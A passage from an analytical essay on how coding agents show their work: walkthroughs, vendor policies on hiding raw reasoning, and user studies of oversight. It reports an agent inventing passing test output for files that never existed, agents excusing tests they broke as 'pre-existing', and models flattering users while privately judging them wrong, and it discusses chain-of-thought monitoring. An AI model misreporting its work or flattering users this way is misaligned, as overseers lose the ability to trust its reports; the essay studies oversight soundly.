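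A more basic weakness of a walkthrough is that the model writes it, so it can be as false as any other closing message. Google's guide nevertheless presents artefacts as proof that an agent has fixed a bug. *Antigravity bug* (2026), a report by another user, describes a false walkthrough. Antigravity displayed changes to seven files, two of them new, and the user clicked "Accept all". The agent then produced a walkthrough with several lines of passing test output. The user searched the disk and the Git history and found that neither new file existed, so the tests could not have run.

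This too is one person's account, and it isn't fully consistent. The person first says that none of the changes existed, then later accepts that one was partly real. The agent told the user that it had invented the test output, but the model generated that explanation too, so it can't confirm what happened. The search of the disk is much better evidence.

If the report is accurate, the user saw text the model had written that looked like command output. A product can prevent this confusion by copying test results directly from the harness's log and labeling them as such. Codex's citations nearly do this, since they point to terminal output that the harness saved, and its diff pane reads the state of the files from Git. The model can still leave out an inconvenient result, so the user also needs a way to check claims that have no citation. If a test suite takes a minute to run, the user can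 run it in the Codex app's terminal and get a result the model didn't write.

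## Raw reasoning, a summary or nothing: what vendors show and why

Users can't check reasoning text against the harness's log the way they can check a claim about test results. The maker of a coding agent also has less control over this text than over file paths and commands, because it usually comes from the model provider's servers and the harness can show only what those servers send.

### The forms in which reasoning arrives

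Raw reasoning includes the model's false starts and abandoned plans. OpenAI says its models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. Anyone can read this text in full with an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer publishes the files needed to run it. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that the model sends its reasoning to a channel labelled "analysis" and its answer to one labelled "final", so whoever runs it can display either or both. OpenAI adds that its hosted models, which customers reach over the internet, will not offer access to raw reasoning for now.

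Summaries vary in usefulness. In an example from Anthropic's *Thinking*, a user asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and the summary contains the three divisions that lead to 21, each of which a reader can check. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks for the capital of France. The answer is six words long, but the summary is more than 70 words long and includes a mention of Paris's history and art and a plan to leave out any fluff. The summary contains no errors, but it doesn't help a reader judge the answer.

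The third form is an encrypted block, like the one that Codex keeps from each round trip. The model needs its earlier reasoning to continue after a tool call, but the vendor may not have kept a copy. The vendor therefore sends the encrypted reasoning to the user's program, which returns it unchanged with the tool's output. The user's computer stores the full reasoning but cannot decrypt it.

Finally, the user may see no reasoning, either because the model skipped it on an easy request or because the product hides it. The two cases look the same on the screen.

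Anthropic and OpenAI also let a model write short notes to the user between tool calls, though these too reach the user as summaries. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model reports that the retry code never refreshes an expired token and says it is about to edit `auth.py`, so a user could object before the edit. But the model may skip any of these notes, and Anthropic warns that its models write fewer in long chains of tool calls, where a user probably needs them most.

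### What each company returns

The table shows what developers received from each company's hosted models in 2026. The OpenAI and Anthropic rows describe November, and the Google row is based on the company's *Gemini thinking* as it stood in June.

| | By default | On request | Raw reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | No readable reasoning | A summary | Not offered |
| Anthropic, newer models | An encrypted block with an empty text field | A summary, or progress notes alone | Not offered through any display setting |
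| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier | A summary, if reasoning is on | An empty text field | Not offered through any display setting |
| Google | No readable reasoning | A summary | Not offered |

Requesting a summary doesn't guarantee one. OpenAI may require an organisation to verify its identity before it provides summaries. According to a reply in the OpenAI forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, missing summaries are expected behaviour for o3 under some conditions, particularly when a request includes tools, which coding agents use in nearly everything they do. The reply also announced an improved system for the GPT-5 models, so the problem may be confined to older ones.

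In 2025, Anthropic made an exception to its rule on raw text by telling customers who needed the full reasoning of Claude 4 models "in rare cases" to contact its sales team. A developer who wants raw reasoning without negotiating a contract has to use an open-weight model.

All three companies charge for the reasoning they withhold. In a sample response from Google, a model uses 297 tokens of reasoning and 171 tokens of output, so the customer sees at most a summary of nearly two-thirds of the tokens it generates. Anthropic notes that omitting the summary makes a response start sooner but doesn't lower its price.

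### How the companies came to hide it

When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it hid the model's raw reasoning from users. OpenAI wanted to monitor that reasoning, for instance for signs that the model was manipulating a user. It argued that monitoring would work only if the company did not train the reasoning to comply with its policies or please users, and it did not want to show users reasoning without that training. It also cited competitive advantage and user experience.

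Anthropic, by contrast, showed the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. It argued that seeing the reasoning would help people understand and check answers, and would let researchers look for contradictions between the reasoning and the answer. It also cautioned that the reasoning shown might not accurately reflect how the model reached its answer. The Claude 4 models, released three months later, returned summaries, although according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still returned its reasoning in full.

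In the same month, May 2025, Google replaced the raw reasoning in AI Studio, its website for trying out its models, with summaries. Google presented this partly as an addition, because developers could now get summaries through its programming interface, which had returned no reasoning for some months. The developers who posted in *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's forum, had asked for raw reasoning through the interface and had now lost it in AI Studio too. The first complaint received 107 likes. One developer thought the summaries could all be reduced to "I am thinking…", and another cancelled a subscription.

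Google soon conceded that the summaries lacked the depth developers needed to debug prompts, and promised earlier notice of changes. Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, wrote that Google could explore restoring raw thoughts to AI Studio. He could also imagine them becoming a "critical requirement" as models used more tools while reasoning. In September 2026, more than a year later, Google was still offering summaries.

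In February 2026, Anthropic introduced a setting that stops the server from sending reasoning summaries to Claude Code. In April, a user who had analysed saved sessions argued that the model was reasoning less than before. Cherny replied that hiding the reasoning was "a UI-only change" that did not affect the reasoning itself or how much of it the model was allowed to do. Users could restore the summaries in their settings.

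His statement is about the model, and it can be true even though users lost more than the on-screen text. Cherny acknowledged that sessions saved on the user's disk no longer contained the reasoning text either. The collapsed file paths, however, had stayed in the log. A user who turns the reasoning summaries back on after a failure will get them for the next session but not for the one that failed.

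### The vendors' reasons, tested

Fear of copying explains more of this pattern than any other reason. A company can train a cheaper model on the output of a better one, which is called distillation, and raw reasoning is valuable for this. OpenAI's servers discard a model's encrypted reasoning if a customer passes it to a less capable model, a different family of models or another organisation's account, and OpenAI calls this one of its "safeguards against distillation". Several Anthropic models may also refuse a request to write out their internal reasoning in the answer. Fear of copying would also explain why OpenAI shows the reasoning of gpt-oss, since a company has less to lose from copies of a model it gives away.

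A commenter replying to Cherny asked why a company would fear distillation if the reasoning doesn't represent what the model is doing. Another answered that the reasoning text improves the model's performance anyway. That answers the question, because a rival wants a model that performs well and doesn't need an accurate description of the original.

A better objection is that a rival might gain little from the content of a trace. According to VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*, the Arizona State University computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati points to experiments in which models trained on false reasoning and correct answers learned to solve problems as well as models trained on carefully prepared reasoning. This may not hold for the largest models. Kambhampati himself still considers traces useful to competitors, and the vendors'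 precautions suggest that vendors do too. Hiding the traces can't stop copying altogether, because rivals can still train on the answers and code.

Anthropic says it returns summaries for "preventing misuse", which it doesn't define. If misuse means distillation, this is the same argument as before. It may also refer to dangerous information that a model works out in its reasoning but leaves out of its answer. Anthropic can address that more narrowly by encrypting only the unsafe part of the reasoning. A filter will miss some dangerous passages, though, so a cautious company could still prefer to summarise everything. A developer whose agent is comparing two timestamps then loses detail without benefiting from the caution.

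Both fears are consistent with Anthropic's offer to discuss full output with certain customers, because Anthropic can vet those customers and hold them to a contract. The offer would be hard to explain if Anthropic's main worry had been that raw reasoning confuses people.

An application that receives no reasoning text can start displaying the answer sooner, and Cherny gave faster responses as a benefit of the change in Claude Code. Speed is a reason to omit summaries when nobody will read them, but a poor reason to withhold raw text, which exists before any summary does. A user called Wowfunhappy asked Cherny whether he could see the actual reasoning and so avoid the delay from summarising. Anthropic describes that delay as minimal, and few users would notice it in an hour-long session.

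Cherny and Kilpatrick both said that few people read the reasoning, but neither gave a figure. Kilpatrick made the claim only about the Gemini app, a general assistant for the public, and accepted that developers in AI Studio had a good case for raw text. Low readership can justify hiding the text by default, but it is no reason to refuse it to someone who asks. If few people read the text, a setting that shows it to them would inconvenience almost nobody else.

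OpenAI's 2024 argument about monitoring deserves more weight, because it concerns safety and applies even if every user wants to read the reasoning. Suppose a model's reasoning says that the user is wrong but that it should stay polite. Developers in the Google thread said they had seen such remarks and found them useful, because the final answers flattered them. A company that displays these remarks will get complaints and be tempted to train the model to stop making them. The model might then write more pleasant reasoning while its answers stayed just as flattering, and the company would have lost a warning sign.

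The weak point in the monitoring argument is that a company could show raw reasoning with a warning, without training it. Competition makes that restraint harder to maintain, but summaries remove most of the difficulty because the company can adjust the tone of the model that writes them without changing the one that reasons. Anthropic's reasoning model never receives the summary of its own work. The monitoring argument therefore supports showing a summary rather than raw text, but it doesn't support showing nothing rather than a summary. It also requires users to rely on the vendor to monitor the reasoning and report what it finds.

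### The case for letting users inspect it

Developers most often argue that reasoning text reveals misunderstandings. One who replied to Cherny said he often noticed, while reading it, that he had left an instruction out of his prompt. In the Google thread, another said he read how the model had broken down his request so that he could correct any misreading in a second attempt. When a diff shows that the agent built the wrong thing, the reasoning can show that the cause was one misread sentence.

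Some users act on the reasoning text while the agent is still working. A developer who posts as gck1 runs programs that search it for certain phrases and interrupt the agent when they appear. If the word "pragmatic" appears, the programs stop the agent and tell it to make the correct fix instead. They also interrupt at "pre-existing issue", because in gck1's experience the agent uses that phrase to excuse tests it has broken. Nobody has to watch the screen, but the programs need reasoning text to search.

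These signals can be wrong. Another developer replied that Claude had correctly identified pre-existing problems in his projects, and those reports would have counted as excuses under gck1's rule. A third had often seen Claude write confused, irrelevant reasoning and then take the right action, so interrupting it would have wasted time. Wowfunhappy mostly avoids this problem by reading the reasoning after a failure, rolling back the changes and trying again with a better prompt.

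Billing is a separate argument for showing raw reasoning. A contributor to the Google thread objected that customers can no longer verify the number of tokens on their bill. All three companies report how many reasoning tokens a response used, but customers have to trust the count. Raw text would let them count the tokens themselves, although an independent auditor could also check the counts without releasing the text.

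Accountability is another concern for businesses. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes looking for the model's reasoning in his own session files and finding only a 600-character encrypted signature, to which Anthropic holds the key. He warns that developers should know this before promising anyone an audit trail, and compares a summary to an image that has lost detail through compression.

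McCanna is right that the user doesn't have a record of the reasoning, but not every audit needs one. An auditor can establish whether an agent opened `.env` from the action log. The reasoning matters more when the auditor wants to know why the agent opened the file, because there is little other evidence. Even then, the raw text would provide only the reason that the model wrote down.

### The case that it misleads them

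Kambhampati mainly objects to treating this text as an explanation at all. VentureBeat quotes a paper in which he and his co-authors argue that calling the text "thoughts" or a "reasoning trace" can be dangerous. The text often looks like a tidy version of the rough notes people write to work something out, so readers assume that the model used its text in the same way and that the text therefore supports the answer. Kambhampati and his co-authors argue that the resemblance is poor evidence for either assumption.

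They support this partly with the experiments on false reasoning. If a model trained on wrong steps can still learn to produce right answers, the steps it writes need not be the reason its answers are right. They also say that companies train reasoning models by rewarding a final answer that passes a check, without evaluating the text before it. This doesn't directly push the text to be accurate, though it could still be accurate if accurate steps help the model reach right answers. The argument therefore removes a reason to trust the text but doesn't show that the text is false. Direct tests of faithfulness are better evidence on that point.

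*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez et al., 2025) similarly argues that a model's written steps can differ from the computation that produced its answer, and that researchers and users should not treat them as an explanation without further checks. Vendors can still show the steps under this view, as long as they don't present them as a verified explanation.

Raw traces may also be too long to help. Kambhampati told VentureBeat that DeepSeek R1 produced 30 pages of "pseudo-English" for a simple planning problem, and that most users can't understand such text. He suggested a cynical explanation for OpenAI's secrecy about o1, which was that people would notice how incoherent its traces were. The developers who complained to Google had evidently found Gemini's traces readable enough to rely on, so readability varies with the model, the task and the reader.

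Summaries solve the problem of length, but by leaving out the model's hesitation they can make an answer look more secure than the raw text would. Kambhampati compared them to a teacher who solves a problem after many false starts and then presents the solution to students in the clearest order. The students learn the solution but not how the teacher found it. His argument therefore doesn't support what vendors do now, which is to withhold the raw text and supply the more polished version on request. Palod and colleagues, a group that includes Kambhampati, tested raw reasoning and summaries on users, along with explanations written after the answer.

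The vendors also encourage the interpretation he warns against. Google advises developers who get an unexpected response to analyse the summary carefully, saying they can see how the model "arrived at its conclusion". More careful advice would be to look for claims they can test.

In the login bug, a developer can check the statement that `exp` is in seconds against the code that creates the token. If the statement is false, the fix is probably wrong, whether or not the statement influenced the model's edit. A developer who accepted the edit unchecked because the diagnosis was fluent would be making the mistake that Kambhampati describes.

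## Whether watching the steps helps people catch mistakes

The developers who wanted Claude Code's file paths back assumed that people who can see an agent's steps catch more of its mistakes. Researchers have tested this most closely on web tasks, not code. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that uses a web browser, runs code and handles files. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

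### Errors missed in a full display

Magentic-UI shows its plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions and a series of screenshots beside a live view of the browser. The researchers first watched people use this display unmodified. Participants ran three assigned tasks at once, so they had to leave the agent working and come back to it.

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong |
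| --- | --- | --- |
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart | 9 | 1 |
| Save a recipe site's tuna appetisers to a file | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

These figures count failures by the user and the agent together, so they don't show what share of errors the users missed. The aquarium task gives a better idea, because in six attempts the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and three users noticed. None of those three reached the right answer.

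The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which changes the price. Only two participants noticed, one because Magentic-UI had prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. The second case is evidence, though from only one person, that people can catch a hidden assumption by watching live.

In the failed pizza attempt, the log listed three items as added to the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart in the browser held only two. Much of Magentic-UI's log is text describing actions, which is closer to narration than to the exact commands in a coding agent's log. Even a perfect record of the agent's three clicks would not have shown whether the restaurant's site accepted them, so the participant needed to look at the cart.

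Some people noticed a problem and accepted it. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway. Another got five of six tuna recipes and thought that was probably good enough. Displaying the agent's steps can't do much about errors like these, since the user has already seen them.

Nine of the 12 found the plans, screenshots or reasoning text too long, too repetitive or hard to connect to meaningful steps. One said that if he didn't check something immediately, it was hard to go back.

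### Three shorter displays

The researchers then made three shorter displays by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. A citation display explained the answer briefly, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met. Below these, it listed the agent's assumptions. In the aquarium task, for example, the agent might assume that the family pays the non-resident price.

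This time participants judged finished tasks. For each design, they saw two wrong answers and one right one, and they still had access to the full Magentic-UI log. They could also reply that they had too little information, and the researchers counted that reply as correct for some tasks.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification | Full Magentic-UI display |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 39% | 52% | 65% | not tested |
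| Right answers judged correctly | 92% | 83% | 100% | not tested |
| Average time per task (seconds) | 391 | 390 | 525 | not tested |
| Average rank for preference (1 is best) | 2.75 | 2.17 | 2.08 | 3.00 |
| Average rank for help with checking | 3.25 | 2.50 | 2.25 | 2.00 |

The specification did best, but its lead is uncertain. The error-finding rates correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23, and each design had its own tasks, so the specification may have had easier ones. Participants also took the longest with it. They turned to the full log eight times when using the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. Some of the specification's success may have come from the log, which people read more effectively when they had a particular requirement to check.

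Participants liked the full display least but ranked it most helpful for checking. A company could therefore get opposite answers depending on whether it asks users which display they prefer or which they would use for checking.

### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

In the comparison of designs, six of the 12 participants accepted at least one wrong result because, they said, the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Another thought he could have followed a similar process himself.

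An outline of the agent's steps is poor evidence that its answer is right, because wrong runs often follow the same outline as right ones. In the aquarium task, the outline would be to find the daily prices, find the pass prices, multiply by four visits and subtract. It would read the same whether the agent found the youth price or made it up. In the login example, "ran the tests" would describe both a full run and a partial one. An outline, like a model's closing summary, should therefore barely affect how much users trust the answer, but it seems to affect their trust a good deal.

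The full log has enough detail to expose the invented price, but the revealing line is one among a great many ordinary ones, and participants had found this log too long to review. Shortening the log makes it readable but removes the kind of detail that contains the error.

An outline can still reveal a missing step. One participant found an error because the flow of decisions never included checking whether a reviewer had a child, which the task required. Others became suspicious when the agent took a route they would not have taken. So outlines help people catch flaws in a plan much more than mistakes in carrying it out.

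I put moderate weight on this explanation. Participants gave their reasons after deciding, and people are not always right about why they decided something. The flowchart emphasized process the most and had the lowest error-finding rate, which fits the explanation, but the difference in tasks could also account for that. None of these studies varied how reasonable a process looked while holding the answer fixed.

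### Faster, more confident and no better at finding errors

In their last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display that combined the specification with the full log. Users could click a requirement or assumption to jump to the matching text and screenshot, and icons marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with a copy of the existing one. In each set, two answers were right and two were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

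| | Existing display | New display | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Seconds taken when the user found the error | 271 | 230 | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when the user missed the error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, reduced slightly to correct for small samples. People who found an error did so 41 seconds faster on average with the new display, and individual times typically differed from the average by about 62 seconds. The gap is therefore about two-thirds of the spread, or 0.65 after the correction. The minus sign means that the new display took less time. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

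The small gain in accuracy did not come from catching more errors. The published percentages and average ratings imply the following counts.

| | Existing display | New display |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers accepted (of 24) | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 24) | 11 | 11 |
| Discrimination (points) | 45.8 | 54.2 |
| False trust | 33.3% | 31.4% |

Users caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Users of the new display were better at telling right answers from wrong ones only because they rejected no right answers, while users of the old display rejected two.

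More worryingly, people using the new display were about as confident in the wrong answers they accepted as in the right ones. Their average confidence was 4.82 for wrong answers and 4.71 for right ones, compared with 3.64 and 5.05 with the existing display. The doubt people felt about wrong answers with the existing display might have led them to check again in everyday work.

The ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers prepared the new display by hand and deliberately followed the agent's account, so if the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the user saw a green tick. One participant said that a tick looks like complete confidence. A product that generated such a checklist automatically would have the same problem unless the ticks were based on something other than the agent's account.

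### What 12 people can show

A sample of 12 is good for discovering how people go wrong, but much less good for measuring the size of an effect. If several people independently accept an answer because its steps look sensible, designers have a real problem to work on, even if they can't say how common it is.

The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized harm to a large benefit, so "no meaningful effect" fairly describes what the researchers saw but doesn't rule out an effect from the display. The interval for error-finding time includes zero, and the interval for confidence barely excludes it. The researchers also looked at several subsets of the answers, which makes it more likely that one stands out by chance. The intervals for time and confidence appear to treat each judgment as coming from a different person, although each participant made eight. The true uncertainty is probably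 somewhat greater than these intervals show.

The rates at which people caught errors are just as imprecise. Thirteen out of 24 is 54%, but if the judgments were independent, the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 72%. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 54% to 70% would need roughly 140 wrong answers for each display.

### Taking part in the steps

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), a larger experiment, tested whether people are better at judging an agent when they take part in its work. In it, 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as paying off a credit card, setting an alarm and booking flights. Only some participants could edit the agent's plan. Separately, some approved or corrected each action, while for others the agent carried out the plan by itself. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already an old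 model at the time, and acted in a simulation.

The researchers asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. They counted trust as calibrated if a person trusted a high-quality plan or distrusted a flawed one. Three of the six original plans were flawed, so someone who trusted every plan without reading it would score 50%. The four groups scored between 50% and 51%.

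The results for single tasks explain this score, because people trusted flawed plans about as much as good ones. Among people who could not edit the plans and let the agent execute them, an average of 87% trusted the good plans and 86% trusted the flawed ones. Among those who could not edit the plans but approved each action, the figures were 87% and 89%. One participant said he mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine", which is the same reaction people had to Magentic-UI's wrong answers.

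This measure is too harsh, because a flawed plan can still work. The credit-card plan was flawed, yet the agent completed the task correctly 78% of the time on its own, so people who trusted the plan were often right about the outcome. The trip-planning plan was excellent, but the agent usually picked an unsuitable itinerary and succeeded only 6% of the time. He and colleagues also measured trust in the finished execution, which avoids this problem. Calibrated trust averaged between 64% and 66% in all four groups, so involvement made no visible difference on that measure either.

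User involvement changed the results, sometimes for the worse. Having users approve each action raised success at trip planning from 6% to 23%, because some of them caught the bad itinerary. Having them edit the alarm plan, which was already correct, lowered success from 95% to 75%.

Taking part also made people less confident and increased their mental effort, whereas Magentic-UI's new display made people more confident. People did not clearly get better at telling correct work from incorrect work in either case. Changes in confidence are therefore a poor guide to whether a display helps.

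Users can also see a problem without being able to fix it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a paper on what agents write about their own work, cites a comparison of ways to oversee computer-use agents. The choice of method affected how many problematic actions users were exposed to more than it affected their ability to correct them.

### Experiments with coding agents

Several 2026 experiments use coding agents, but none makes the full comparison needed to tell whether watching the steps helps people catch mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with an agent. The agent produced correct code, code with a silent defect that passed the available checks, or code that visibly failed. Participants readily caught the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, because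 they ran generic checks that could not reveal the defect or misread evidence of it.

This result is useful for designing displays because it suggests that people look closely only when something has plainly gone wrong. But Dissanayake and colleagues varied the kind of defect, not what the agent showed of its work. If an agent reads the wrong file without triggering an error, a list of file reads contains no sign of failure.

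In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of displaying a coding agent's work. They took excerpts from ten real coding sessions and wrote a multiple-choice question about each, such as where an error occurred or what caused it. Twenty people who had used coding agents answered half the questions with the ordinary log from OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and the other half with VibeTrace, which draws the session as a diagram and marks failed actions in red.

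| | OpenCode's log | VibeTrace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 76% | 95% |
| Average time per question (seconds) | 99.7 | 44.0 |

Layout clearly matters, at least for questions like these. The 76% also shows that people can get a good deal out of a plain log when they know what to look for. They knew from the question that there was an error to find, whereas a developer glancing at a running agent hasn't been told that.

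A smaller study, *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026), also didn't test whether people notice failures, because it asked its ten technical participants to explain failures they already knew had happened. The participants identified root causes with 42% accuracy from raw logs and 89% from a structured explanation with a diagram, but each person saw only one failure in each format.

The only direct comparison of reviews with and without an agent's log uses models as the reviewers. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 339 pieces of code that agents had written for 113 tasks. A model compared the code with reference solutions to produce a list of 882 known problems. Review agents then looked for problems using the diff and the repository, with or without the log of how the code was written.

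The reviewers found an average of 23.0% of the listed problems with the diff and repository alone, and 25.9% with the full log. The log helped in only four of the six combinations of coding and reviewing software. Four other ways of selecting, organising or consulting the log did better, with gains of 4.1 to 7.3 percentage points over the diff and repository alone. The best was a map that linked claims to evidence, at 30.4%. These figures don't count false alarms, so a reviewer that simply flagged more problems would also score higher.

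An agent's log can help a reviewer catch a mistake even when the log is wrong, because it can show the reviewer exactly what to test. In one example, an agent was adding a feature to cattrs, a Python library that converts plain data into typed objects. Developers can register their own conversion functions with the library, and the agent wrote in its log that the new feature would still use them. The reviewer tested this with a function that always returns 999. The new code returned 1, so it had ignored the function and the agent's claim was false.

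Reading the full log gave the reviewing models in Luo and colleagues' study a small and uneven gain. Models don't tire over a long log, so I would expect a tired person to gain less from the same text. A person who knows the project could gain more, because the models had to infer from the repository what the developers already knew.

Neither these experiments nor the earlier test of the module graph measured how many mistakes programmers catch with and without an action log. Both sides in the dispute over Claude Code's file names therefore argued without that comparison, which would be the most directly relevant evidence.

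### From web pages to a familiar codebase

Programmers working on their own code can recognise some mistakes on sight, an advantage that the web studies mostly removed. Magentic-UI's users had no way to tell that a youth price was wrong just by looking at it. Btown, the chief technology officer who wanted to see file names, can recognise the wrong payment directory from its path, which is short enough to read. The web studies therefore probably make watching look less useful than it is for catching mistakes about where the agent should work.

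But knowledge helps only if the display brings it to mind. People generally know which state they live in, yet hardly anyone noticed that the agent had made an assumption about residency. The comparison is a little unfair, because the family in the task was invented and participants had no money at stake. Still, a developer may know that `exp` is in seconds and not think of it while reading a list of files.

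Familiar steps can also be more persuasive. One reason Magentic-UI's users gave for accepting wrong answers was that the agent's approach resembled their own. Suppose an agent opens `auth.ts`, then its test file, makes an edit and runs the tests. An experienced developer would probably have done the same, so the developer who knows the code best may approve the work quickly, even though they may also be quick to notice an unusual step.

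The web participants could often redo the task themselves in a few minutes, and many did. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think this may have reduced the difference in results between the two displays. A programmer can't redo an agent's two-hour change to a large codebase that quickly, so they depend more on what the product shows, and the choice of display could matter more. But programmers also have test suites, and a failing test is the kind of visible signal that people in the Python experiment rarely missed, so the log matters most for defects that the tests don't cover.

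Two of the three Magentic-UI studies used only finished tasks, while many of Claude Code's critics wanted to stop the agent in its first few seconds. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it works and reviewing the result. The controlled Magentic-UI study tests only reviewing the result. The web studies offer little evidence on monitoring beyond the participant who happened to look up while the agent was assuming where the family lived.

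My guess is that showing file paths helps developers who know the code notice when an agent has started in the wrong place, but does little to help them catch a subtle mistake the agent makes after reading the right files. An experiment could test this by planting both kinds of mistake in developers' own projects and hiding the paths from half of the developers. It would also need to record how long they spend watching.

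## Whether reading the reasoning makes trust more accurate

Researchers have tested the effect of reasoning text on readers more directly than the effect of file paths. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, people saw a model's answers with its reasoning in various forms, or sometimes without it, and then judged the answers or the reasoning. The problems came from law-school admission tests, science exams, general knowledge and moral dilemmas, but not from programming. In the largest experiment to include a group without reasoning, the text made people trust the model more but did not improve their answers. A small experiment by Palod and colleagues provides the best evidence that reasoning text can help people tell right answers from wrong ones, although the researchers themselves concluded almost the opposite.

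### More trust, but no better answers

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, gave 559 people ten logic problems modeled on the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Participants had to consult a model at least once per problem and could ask it follow-up questions before giving their own answer. The researchers chose the problems so that the model answered five of the ten correctly, which meant that someone who always copied it would score five. One group saw only the model's answers, and another saw each answer with a short reasoning summary. The third group read the full reasoning trace first and could then press a button to see the answer.

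| Average | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problems solved (of 10) | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the model (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 43.9 | 45.6 | 45.2 |
| Extra confidence when right (points of 100) | 6.5 | 6.2 | 4.7 |

The fairest comparison is between the answer-only and summary groups, because both used GPT-5. Summaries raised trust by 0.22 points, a small increase that chance would rarely produce, but left scores almost unchanged. The published averages and spreads imply a 95% interval from about 0.4 fewer problems solved to 0.2 more, so the experiment was large enough to rule out a large benefit. Fernandes and colleagues had predicted that summaries and full traces would each improve scores.

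The full-trace group solved 0.7 fewer problems than the answer-only group, but the cause is uncertain. GPT-5 does not show its raw reasoning, so the full-trace group used gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open-weight model. The two models did equally well on the ten problems, but gpt-oss-20b may have handled follow-up questions worse. The full-trace group was also the only one that had to press a button to see the answer. Fernandes and colleagues argue that the button should have helped, by giving people time to think for themselves, and that the harm occurred despite it. That is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effects of the reasoning trace, the model and the button.

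No format helped people judge their own performance. Every group overestimated its score, and the full-trace group overestimated the most (by 2.4 problems). After each problem, participants also rated their confidence in their answer from 0 to 100. They were only slightly more confident when right than when wrong, and the small differences in this gap between groups could easily be chance.

Fernandes and colleagues also calculated a Brier score, which measures how far stated confidence is from the outcome:

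*Brier score = average of (c − y)²*

Here *c* is the person's confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and *y* is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better, and someone who leaves the slider at 50 every time scores 0.25. The averages were 0.289 with answers only, 0.296 with summaries and 0.342 with full traces. On average, participants in every group would have scored better by leaving the slider at 50.

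These figures measure people's confidence in their own answers, which is related to but not the same as their trust in the model's answers. Fernandes and colleagues did not report how often people accepted the model's right answers or how often they accepted its wrong ones, so discrimination, the difference between those two rates, can't be calculated.

Judging by their comments, about 35% of the full-trace group treated the model mainly as a source of answers, compared with 28% of the summary group. Another 21% of the full-trace group and 29% of the summary group worked out their own answer and then compared it with the model's reasoning. A tenth of the full-trace group found the text a burden, and one person asked the model to "dumb it down".

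Workload ratings did not differ reliably between groups, but sessions took longer with reasoning text. They averaged 43 minutes with answers only, 51 with full traces and 59 with summaries. Only the trace and summary groups had to answer questions about the reasoning, which took up part of the extra time, so it is unclear how much time the reading itself added.

People who said they planned, monitored and evaluated their thinking more carefully also overestimated their scores slightly more. A survey in which developers say they check an agent's reasoning carefully would therefore be weak evidence that they do.

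### Recalculating a result on false trust

Palod and colleagues showed each participant eight answers that DeepSeek R1 had given to maths, physics and chemistry questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and asked them to judge whether each was correct. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow the subject but usually could not solve the problems themselves. They earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

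There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other four also saw either the raw trace, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments on both sides. Other models wrote the summaries and the arguments.

The paper's results for raw traces do not support two claims in its abstract. The first is that reasoning traces are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it is correct. The second is that arguments on both sides were the only format that improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

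For each group, Palod and colleagues report recall, which is the share of right answers that people accepted, and accuracy, which is the share of all judgments that were correct. Half the answers were right, so accuracy is the average of two percentages, right answers accepted and wrong answers rejected. The share of wrong answers accepted follows from this:

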